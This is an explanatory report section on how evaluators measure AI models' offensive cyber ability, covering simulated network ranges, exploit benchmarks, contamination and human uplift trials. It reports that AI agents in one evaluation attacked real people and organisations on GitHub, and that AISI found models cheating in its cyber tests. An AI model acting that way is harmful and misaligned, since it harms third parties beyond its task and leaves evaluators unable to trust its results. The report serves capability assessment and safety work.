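A capture-the-flag task covers only a small part of an attack, so evaluators test whole attacks on a simulated network called a cyber range. Several thresholds refer to "end-to-end" attacks or to the compromise of a corporate network, and range results are the most direct evidence of whether a model has reached them.

### What a range adds to single tasks

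In a cyber range, a mistake on one step can affect later ones, unlike in a set of separate tasks. An agent that overlooks something on the first machine may be unable to reach the second, and may spend hours trying before it works out why. The agent also has to decide where to go next, which the instructions for a single task usually specify. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test skills only in isolation. Real attacks link dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network.

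Small differences in consistency matter even more in a range than in the earlier example of ten steps in a row. Over 32 steps that must all succeed, an agent that is 90% reliable at each step will finish about 3% of its attempts, and one that is 99% reliable will finish 72%. Real agents can often retry a step, but the arithmetic helps explain why one model can almost never finish a range while a slightly more reliable successor usually does.

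Models can do much better on single tasks than on whole attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, the testing company whose work on token budgets came up earlier, compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time on average in short, well-defined exercises in attacking networks, but only 27% of the time on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten multi-stage scenarios. The individual steps in the scenarios may also be harder, so the need to link them may not account for the whole difference. Still, a developer who looked only at the 94% would have greatly overestimated how often the model could carry an attack through.

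Single tasks can also rank models differently than attacks that span several systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's results for two close rivals in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced set, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview did slightly better on AISI's simulated corporate network. Neither gap is large enough to show which model was more capable.

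### How evaluators score a range

That simulated network is The Last Ones, the 20-hour test mentioned earlier. Its 32 steps run from studying the network to taking it over completely. AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes and the number of runs in which it finishes the whole attack.

Counting steps is most useful while no model can finish the attack, because evaluators can still see which models got further. Once models begin to finish, the average becomes harder to interpret. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. Three of the Mythos Preview runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only a little more than Opus 4.6. For a threshold that concerns whole attacks, the three completions matter much more than the rise in the average.

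Range runs use a lot of computation, so evaluators do few of them, and the measured success rates are imprecise. Three completions in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex 15 times each with up to 10 million tokens, but only five times each with up to 100 million. A model with a 30% success rate would fail all five runs about one time in six. AISI could therefore have missed an older model's ability to finish occasionally, although these models' lower step counts make that unlikely.

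Because results depend on the token budget, as described earlier, a finding that a model "cannot" complete a range applies only to the budget the evaluators allowed.

Evaluators also have to check how a model reached its result. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model succeeds through an accident of the test environment, the run may count as a success without showing the skill the evaluators wanted to measure. Reading the records of these runs is slow because one attempt can last many hours. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did, find the parts that need close attention and check their interpretation against the record.

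Evaluators also have to keep the attack inside the test. In one cyber evaluation, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, as was standard practice. The agents then took sustained action against real people and organisations, including malicious activity on GitHub, a platform where developers share code. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and later changed its security arrangements. The incident is a reason for caution about connecting ranges to the outside world, which would be a simple way to make them more realistic.

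### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI published results for three ranges in 2026. The table gives the number of runs in which each model completed the whole attack.

| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
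| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | None |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5, first report | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 was the second. The Decoder reproduces an AISI chart in which both models average about 22 steps with 100 million tokens. If the two were equally good, Mythos Preview would still lead by at least one run about half the time, so the first results don't show which model is better.

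A few weeks later Mythos Preview had doubled its completions from three to six, probably mainly because AISI had tested a different version of the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that some early evaluations used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and that this changed when evaluators tested the newer one. The range results alone would be weak evidence of an improvement. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still come out ahead by at least this much nearly one time in five. GPT-5.5's own change from two completions to three could be due to luck alone.

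The success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because no model had completed it before. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. It had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so its ability to attack the industrial part was not really tested. The newer version completed the whole range in three of ten runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

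The newer Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, which has seven steps, half as often as The Last Ones, which has 32. If the steps within each range were equally hard, these completion rates would imply a success rate of about 84% per step on Cooling Tower and over 98% on The Last Ones. Steps are therefore convenient divisions of a particular attack and have no fixed size, so a threshold that required a model to complete a 30-step attack would mean little unless it also named the range.

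The conditions on both ranges favoured the attacker. Neither range had active defenders or defensive tools, and a model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which a real intruder would first have had to gain. AISI also turned off the cyber safeguards, as it routinely does to measure the most that a model can do.

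AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once somebody had gained access to the network. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the range contained nothing harder than a weakly defended network. Anthropic put much the same limit on its claim in the model's system card, which refers to small enterprise networks with weak security.

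### Zero Energy

AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the first results.

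The Last Ones had a deliberately planted weak path that the model had to find and follow, so the evaluators knew an attack was possible and could list its steps in advance. Zero Energy has no planted path. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report on the tests, describes it as a "threat-modelled, security design reviewed enterprise network". The evaluators did not know whether any route through it existed, so they could only define a final objective and see whether the model reached it.

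The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research areas. Its protections include a dedicated machine for sensitive administrative work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each computer that detects or blocks suspicious activity). The models began with access to the network but no login for the company's systems. AISI gave them no guidance beyond their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research area's Windows systems.

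GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November as a successor to GPT-6 Astra, reached the objective in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be far above the rates on The Last Ones in the spring. AISI counted only "completed runs" for GPT-6 Astra, and at least one run evidently didn't finish. If a technical fault ended that run, AISI was right to exclude it, but if the model ran out of time, the run should probably count as a failure. One such failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's success rate to 92%, which would hardly change the conclusion.

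Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The five hours in that headline refer to one run of 5 hours and 18 minutes, which cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
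| Median time per solution | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per solution | $429 | $168 |

Both models succeeded on every attempt the first time AISI used Zero Energy, so only the differences in time and cost showed that the newer model was better. The cost is also very low by human standards, since $168 would pay for about 40 minutes of an expert's time at the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues used in their survey of attack costs.

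How the models worked may matter more than their scores. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools rather than relying only on known ones. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges, but those ranges may have given models less reason for it, since a model that can follow a planted route doesn't need to do research.

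#### The setup error

A misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal services directly. AISI had planned for them to have to compromise the company's outward-facing machines first.

Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could get into a well-protected network from outside and then move through it. Because of the router error, the results support a claim only about moving through the network. The outer machines might have stopped some or all of the runs, and AISI would have to correct the router and repeat the test to find out how many.

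The error doesn't fully explain the result. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though it presumably had the same advantage, since the mistake was in the range itself. The models also still had to overcome the internal protections. Real networks contain configuration mistakes that their owners don't know about, so finding and exploiting one is a realistic part of an attack. A security review by several expert organisations missed this one, so it would be unwise to assume that an ordinary company's network has fewer such mistakes.

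#### The other conditions

AISI again tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. They would first have to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are more relevant to what an attacker could do with stolen model weights, or with a future model of equal ability that anyone can download.

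Zero Energy also lacked a protection that its design called for. AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that isolates login credentials from the rest of the system, because they did not work well with the software that simulated the network. Credentials are central to controlling a Windows network, so this may have made the objective easier to reach.

The software updates on the Zero Energy range dated from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra there from 10 to 13 November, so flaws that vendors had fixed in the meantime could still have been open. Meta's example of a well-protected corporate network is "fully patched". Zero Energy would probably fall short of that standard, although plenty of real companies leave updates uninstalled for longer.

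The objective was also narrow. A model succeeded by proving that it had administrative control of one area. It did not have to find valuable data, remove it unnoticed or do lasting damage. Administrative control makes many of those things easier, but a threshold based on severe harm depends on whether a model can do them.

Zorz notes AISI's warning that the models could do better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. So far it has reported results on this range only for OpenAI's models, but it expects to test other companies' models.

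### CyScenarioBench

Irregular's CyScenarioBench is a second measure of the same change. Its scenarios test whether a model can plan an attack, adapt to unexpected events and recover when an intermediate step fails. Recovery is hard to observe in a short task because a model that fails can usually only start again.

GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, more than double the 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If each scenario counts equally, Astra's average success rate in those nine was about two-thirds. A model that sometimes succeeded in all ten scenarios could also have averaged 59%. The difference matters because repeated attempts help only with attacks that the model can sometimes complete.

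Irregular and AISI both found a large gap between the same two models on separately built tests, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one network. However, the size of the gap depends on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about a quarter of CyScenarioBench but did not solve Zero Energy, so a developer who used only Zero Energy might have thought the older model harmless.

Irregular also concludes that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that Astra broke into a hardened network every time, but the two may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular bases its assessment on all its tests, including some in which models attack current real-world products, and doesn't define "fully hardened". AISI's network followed many recommended practices but had the gaps described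 above. Both statements can be true, but each alone would give a reader a very different idea of whether Astra can defeat hardened targets, as OpenAI's Critical level requires.

### The missing defenders

The most common objection to range results is that nobody was defending the network. A real intruder has to avoid detection as well as find a way through. In a range where alarms have no consequences, a model can try every attack it can generate, and its success rate includes attempts that a security team might have stopped in the first hour.

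Active defenders could greatly reduce an attack's chance of success. If a model would always complete a 32-step attack when left alone, but defenders had a 5% chance at each step of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, the attack would succeed only 19% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, it would succeed 72% of the time. None of AISI's published ranges measures this chance, although the outcome depends heavily on it. The attack's duration also matters. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took nearly two days, which would give a security team that watches its network around the clock a good opportunity to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would fit into a single night.

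AISI accepted the objection from the start, and said in April that future work would use ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy carries out part of that plan with automated endpoint protection, so the models had to work against software designed to interfere with them. But it has no security operations centre to watch for alerts, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion, so the models did not face the much larger obstacle of a defender who sees an alert and disconnects the machine.

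The objection that test ranges lack defenders matters little for some organisations. A small company may have no one to respond to an alarm at night, or at all. AISI's April conclusion was about weakly defended systems, for which a range without defenders is a fairly realistic test. An attacker who can run a model cheaply against many organisations could also concentrate on the ones that don't respond. The objection is much stronger when a threshold refers to well-protected targets, as Meta's first outcome and OpenAI's Critical level do, because most organisations that protect their networks well also monitor them.

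One group of Irregular's short exercises tests evasion, the ability to avoid or get past defences that would detect an attack. GPT-6 Astra succeeded only slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on these exercises, 52% of the time compared with 51%. It improved much more at attacking. Its average for finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from Sol's 85%, and its average on CyScenarioBench was more than double Sol's.

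This suggests that success on undefended ranges may overstate how quickly the danger to well-monitored networks is growing. But this is a single small comparison, since Irregular's set has 22 short exercises across three subjects. A success rate of about half is also still a concern, because defenders need to catch more than half of all intruders. Rodriguez and colleagues found the opposite pattern in early 2025, when avoiding detection was the strongest category for Gemini 2.0 Flash and exploiting flaws was the weakest. The two results can't be compared directly because the tasks were different, but they show that progress in one part of an attack doesn't reliably predict progress in another.

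The result of a test with defenders would depend on how skilled they were, how many other alerts they had to deal with and whether they knew that an attack was coming. People in an exercise are usually more alert than people on an ordinary night shift. Human defenders would also make each run expensive, and evaluators already struggle to do more than about ten runs. Tests with an AI defender would be cheaper and easier to repeat, but the score would measure one model against another and would change whenever someone improved the defending model.

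### What a range success shows about a real network

A range differs from a real network in more than its defenders. Zero Energy is small, which makes it easier for an attacker to explore. It also runs entirely on the company's own machines, which AISI notes is unusual today because most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. Taking over Zero Energy therefore doesn't show that a model can attack those services.

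Other differences probably make the range harder to attack than a real network. Zero Energy has no real users for an attacker to deceive, and it has none of the old software and forgotten accounts that build up in a company over the years. Security experts designed it all at once and checked the design. A typical company of the same size would almost certainly have more weaknesses, even if it also had a security team.

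These differences don't cancel out, so a success rate on a range can't be converted into a success rate against real companies. A range is better at showing what a model can do under stated conditions. The Last Ones showed in April that a model could complete a long attack on a weak network. Zero Energy showed in November that models could find their own way through a much stronger network from a favourable starting point, when nobody responded to the attack. These results undermine the argument that a model is safe because it can't link the steps of an attack, but they don't rule out the argument that a good security team would stop it.

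The NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's results, that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It reached this view without waiting for a test with defenders. That is a sensible reading of incomplete evidence for an organisation deciding how to protect itself, because it could be harmed if its defenders turned out to be too slow. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs to be more exact about which network the model defeated and whether its route depended on flaws that nobody knew about.

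## How evaluations test the discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws

Companies can install updates to protect themselves against known flaws, but not against zero-days. Most frameworks treat zero-days as a sign of serious capability partly for this reason and partly because finding them is expensive. Zero-days also help evaluators separate skill from memory, since a model can't have learned about a flaw from its training data if nobody had found it.

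### Known and unknown flaws

Much of the harm comes from known flaws. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that many devices remain unpatched after the vendor releases a fix. In the meantime, the patch helps attackers by showing them where the flaw is.

A known flaw can be as dangerous to users as an unknown one if they have no update to install. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, and about $1,000 of computing was enough for an attack. The flaws weren't zero-days, because Mozilla knew about them, so a threshold that counted only zero-days would miss this ability.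 OpenAI's High level could cover it, because that level refers to "operationally relevant" flaws.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Making a program crash may reveal a flaw, but an attacker usually needs to control what the program does. Many crashes never give an attacker that control, and modern software has protections designed to prevent it. Bugcrowd, a security company involved in one of the newer benchmarks, argues that the difference between a crash and a full attack affects how fast defenders need to patch.

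Anthropic measures discovery and exploitation with an internal test called OSS-Fuzz, named after the Google project that supplies its targets. The model receives a fully patched open-source program and a place to start, but no clues about any flaw. The test has about 830 starting points in 228 projects. Causing a crash earns a fifth of the marks, and taking control of the program earns full marks. The table combines results from Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026).

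| Model | Crash or better | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 targets |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 targets |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 targets |

The crash rate has levelled off at about 80%, while the number of full successes has kept rising. Opus 5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not train specifically for cyber tasks, is almost exactly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, so a developer who counted only crashes would have thought the two equally dangerous. Even Mythos 5.1 took full control of only about 2% of the targets. Anthropic chose starting points where programs were already known to crash, so the crash rate would probably be lower on randomly chosen software.

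Defenders can repair a flaw without exploiting it, so the ability to find flaws is especially useful to them. According to The Decoder, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 unknown flaws in Firefox 150, some up to 20 years old. Anthropic's safeguards allow for this defensive use. Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, will look for flaws in source code for any user. It won't search compiled programs for flaws, because Anthropic considers that more often an attacker's technique.

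Headlines can conflate discovering flaws with exploiting them. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) also credits the model with 948 working exploits for Linux. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) adds that the model had reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. "Reproduced" suggests that people already knew about those flaws. If so, the 81 Firefox flaws measure discovery and the 948 Linux exploits measure exploitation, but neither figure shows how often the model can both find an unknown flaw and exploit it.

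### Saturation

Capture-the-flag tasks were the standard test until models became too capable for them. OpenAI's best score on its own set nearly tripled in three months, to 76% in November 2025. By the following April, Anthropic had run 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks ten times each with its Mythos Preview model, which succeeded every time. Anthropic decided that Cybench was no longer informative enough about frontier models, and later stopped running it.

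A test can saturate before any model scores 100%. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each of which describes a known flaw in open-source software and asks the model to trigger it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%, Mythos Preview 83% and Mythos 5 84%, after which Anthropic retired the test. Mythos 5 caused some crash in 99.4% of the tasks, so in nearly all the tasks it failed, it crashed the program without triggering the flaw described. A higher score would therefore have depended mostly on triggering the intended flaw, which may matter little to an attacker who has found another.

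Saturated benchmarks, where scores are close to the maximum, can hide large differences between models. Epoch AI notes that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were saturated, so they gave little sign that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic released it. Two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared within about a month. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control through 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model did so with more than two.

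A saturated test can still help rule out danger in a weak model, which will fail it. But a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the hardest task. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for the Critical level, it retired its capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, the tests it had used for High.

### The Firefox 147 test

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview introduced a test based on flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had since fixed. The model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. It had to choose a promising one and turn it into an attack that could run any code. It made five attempts starting from each group, or 250 in all. The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, without the sandbox that normally separates it from the rest of the computer. The test therefore measures exploitation, but covers only the first stage of breaking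 out of a browser.

Opus 4.6 had been much better at finding these flaws than exploiting them, with two successes in several hundred earlier attempts. Mythos Preview usually succeeded. But Anthropic noticed that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. It repeated the test without them. *Firefox 147*, an online summary that transcribes the charts in Anthropic's card, gives the results for Mythos Preview:

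| Version of the test | Full success | Partial or full success |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 72.4% | 84.0% |
| Two easiest flaws removed | 4.4% | 85.2% |

Without the two easiest flaws, the model still nearly always got partway but rarely finished. The 72.4% figure looks precise because it comes from 250 runs, but most of the successes used the same two flaws. It is still the more relevant figure for an attacker who wants to break into this one program, since two usable flaws are plenty. Anthropic's count of four flaws across the whole exercise is a better measure of how many different flaws the model can exploit. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

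Removing the two flaws had the opposite effect on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate of partial or full success rose from 4.4% to 12.0%. After reading a few of its runs, Anthropic suggested that the model recognised the two flaws as the best candidates and wasted its effort on them. Without them it explored more widely. A low score can therefore reflect a poor choice of target as well as a lack of skill.

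Later models have nearly saturated the full version. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 98.0%, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview when Anthropic retested it alongside Mythos 5. Anthropic's June and September cards don't give results for the harder version, so Mythos 5.1 may have reached 98.0% mainly by exploiting the same two flaws almost every time.

### Contamination and fresh flaws

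ExploitBench was a hard test for only a few months. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, and the patches that fixed them. It checks 16 stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. In September 2026, Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded, so Astra's 100% does not mean that every attempt succeeded. Anthropic counted each run separately and reported that Mythos 5.1 achieved full control in 222 of 410, or 54%. Part of the gap between the two scores therefore comes from how the companies count. A model with an independent 54% chance on every attempt at every flaw would succeed at least once in five attempts about 98% of the time. Mythos 5.1's successes probably cluster on the easier flaws, so it might not come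 that close to Astra under OpenAI's scoring.

OpenAI also suspected contamination, because Astra's training data could have included information about these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, which dated from 2023, but then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to take control. So a model can benefit from contamination without having memorised the answer to a particular task, since training data about a similar flaw may be enough.

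ExploitGym tries to avoid giving credit for attacks that use the wrong flaw. An AI model judges whether each attack used the intended one. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks when only the intended flaw counted, and on 226 when any flaw did. The *ExploitGym* paper reports 120 successes for GPT-5.5 under the stricter rule. The stricter count is a better measure of the skill being tested, but the looser count is closer to what matters to a victim. One weakness of the judging is that in Anthropic's September results, each model judged its own attacks.

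Memorization doesn't explain all of the success on old flaws. Cheng and colleagues describe a case in which Mythos Preview produced a more reliable attack than any publicly known one for the same flaw. Seunghyun Lee, who built ExploitBench with David Brumley, had privately discussed the attack's technique with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the technique that the model could have used.

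To get a cleaner result for Astra, OpenAI built a new set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two undisclosed flaws and used them in its attacks, so the evaluation partly tested its ability to exploit unknown flaws. Finding and using those two flaws is stronger evidence of skill than Astra's score on the test.

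Fresh flaws remove most of the contamination, but the set will lose its value for any model trained on data from after August 2026. The set also has only 20 flaws, so each one accounts for five percentage points of the score. Fresh material can also be too easy. OpenAI used a new benchmark, SRE-Bench, to test whether Astra could work out what compiled programs do. It drew on 19 privately developed programs so that no model could have seen them. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges when given four attempts at each, so the benchmark was nearly saturated when OpenAI first reported it.

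### Tests on current products

Evaluators can avoid both problems by asking a model to attack current products. Each of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber gives the model a security objective for real software or hardware, with no planted flaw or set route. Some challenges require finding a new flaw, but others may need only a known flaw in a realistic setup, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the model discovers new flaws.

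| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The zero-days that Astra found affected browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. GPT-5.6 Sol had missed several of them.

The difficulty grades didn't predict the results very well. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three grades. Irregular assigned the grades in advance, and experts may misjudge what will be hard for a model. The Elite grade does seem to be harder, since Astra failed all seven challenges. If it had the same 39% chance on each of them as on the Hard ones, it would fail all seven only about 3% of the time. But if its chance were 20%, it would fail them all about one time in five, so the result doesn't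 show that it can't solve Elite challenges.

A test on real products also has no known maximum score. When a model fails, it may have missed a flaw, or there may have been none that anyone could exploit in the time available. Astra's 38% could be a modest share of what was possible or most of it. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to interpret, because Irregular gave both models the same version of the test. Such comparisons get harder to repeat as vendors patch the flaws that models find and evaluators report.

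OpenAI's Sandbox Bench raises the same issue on a smaller scale. It has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to isolate models, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved ten challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on these components alone, so a model that got through one would still face other layers of security.

The expert-led browser and kernel tests described earlier come closest to a complete attack on a hardened product. In the browser test, Astra escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. ExploitBench and the Firefox 147 test stop well short of this, at the JavaScript engine, and Irregular's browser challenge had the content sandbox switched off. In the kernel test, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

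Astra had the source code in both tests, which it would not have for many commercial products. Its result on SRE-Bench suggests that lacking source code may be less of an obstacle than it used to be. OpenAI withheld the products' names for a good reason, which is that some copies may still be unpatched, but outsiders therefore can't check how well protected the two targets were.

### Breadth and depth

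In December 2025 OpenAI said that a model could reach High by developing "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". By that reading, zero-days alone don't separate High from Critical. The first route to Critical also requires the model to work without human intervention, and to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Evidence for it must therefore show both that the model can take full control of a well-protected target and that it can succeed against many targets. The published tests differ in which of these they measure.

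| Test | Must the model find the flaw? | Range of targets | Highest result given above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | No | One browser engine | Astra: all 41 flaws, within five attempts each |
| Firefox 147 | No | One browser engine | Mythos 5.1: 98.0% of runs |
| OSS-Fuzz | Yes | 228 open-source projects | Mythos 5.1: top score on 17 of about 830 targets |
| Sandbox Bench | Yes | 22 software components | Astra: 10 |
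| FrontierCyber | In some challenges | Real software and hardware, 226 challenges | Astra: 86 |
| Expert-led tests | Yes | A browser and a kernel | Astra: both |

A large number of exploits may cover only a few products. The 41 flaws in ExploitBench are all in one engine, and the 948 exploits credited to GPT-6 Cyber are all for Linux. But many servers and devices run Linux, so one good exploit could affect a wide range of critical systems. OpenAI doesn't say whether "many systems" means many products or many installations of a few.

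Separate tests measured the breadth and depth of Astra's skill. FrontierCyber covers many kinds of product, but Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target. The expert-led tests used hardened targets, but OpenAI reports only two. Together, the results make it likely that Astra's skill is general, since a model that can attack browsers, kernels, phones and databases is unlikely to rely on a trick that works for only one of them. This is still an inference from separate results, and OpenAI hasn't published how many hardened products Astra attempted.

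The tests address "critical" even less. OpenAI left the word out in its September announcement, which described the threshold as the ability to exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". A reader could fairly call browsers and operating systems critical because so many people depend on them. But if the word refers to systems such as those that run power stations or hospitals, none of the tests in the table targets one directly.

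A month later Anthropic reported a somewhat broader result. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), an unreleased model combined flaws into five working attacks in laboratory tests. The targets were two major browsers and two major operating systems from several makers, and the reported flaws have since been patched. Five is still few to count as "many", and a count of successes doesn't show how often the model failed.

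Anthropic defines its levels differently. Its September card gives the wording of the two cyber tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques but depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model runs operations completely on its own, with "novel offensive capability development". Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability", although the model had taken control of 17 programs in OSS-Fuzz by exploiting flaws it had to find itself. Anthropic evidently doesn't count exploiting a new flaw as novel in itself, whereas OpenAI gives new zero-days as an example of a novel operation. The two companies could therefore get the same result from a zero-day test but disagree about whether the model had reached a threshold.

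## What trials with people and real incidents show about uplift

Amazon's threshold and most of Microsoft's are about the help a model gives people, but most published cyber evaluations test a model working alone. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests don't show what people can do with the same model. People may do worse than the model would alone, for instance if a beginner gives it poor instructions or trusts a false answer. They may also do better if they can get it past a point where it would have got stuck.

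### How a trial measures uplift

A controlled trial compares how many people succeed, and how long they take, with and without the model. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a large difference probably comes from the model. Researchers can also pair people of similar experience and give the model to one person in each pair, or have everyone do one task with the model and another without it.

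The same result can sound large or small depending on how researchers express it. A gain of 18 percentage points is a tenfold increase if it takes the success rate from 2% to 20%, but an increase of less than a third if it takes the rate from 60% to 78%.

Most trials are small because skilled participants are expensive. Suppose 20% of 40 people succeed without a model and 38% of another 40 succeed with one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 37. This result is not statistically significant, but it is compatible with the model nearly tripling the success rate. A trial also can't measure uplift on a task that nobody in either group completes.

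### The published trials

Four trials give a usable comparison. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that Meta ran on its own employees. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studies reverse engineering. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Yu and colleagues ran the most recent trial, which tested people using an AI agent.

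| Trial | Participants | AI | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 62, half of them security experts | Llama 3 405B | Novices completed 22% more phases of an attack, experts 6% fewer; neither significant |
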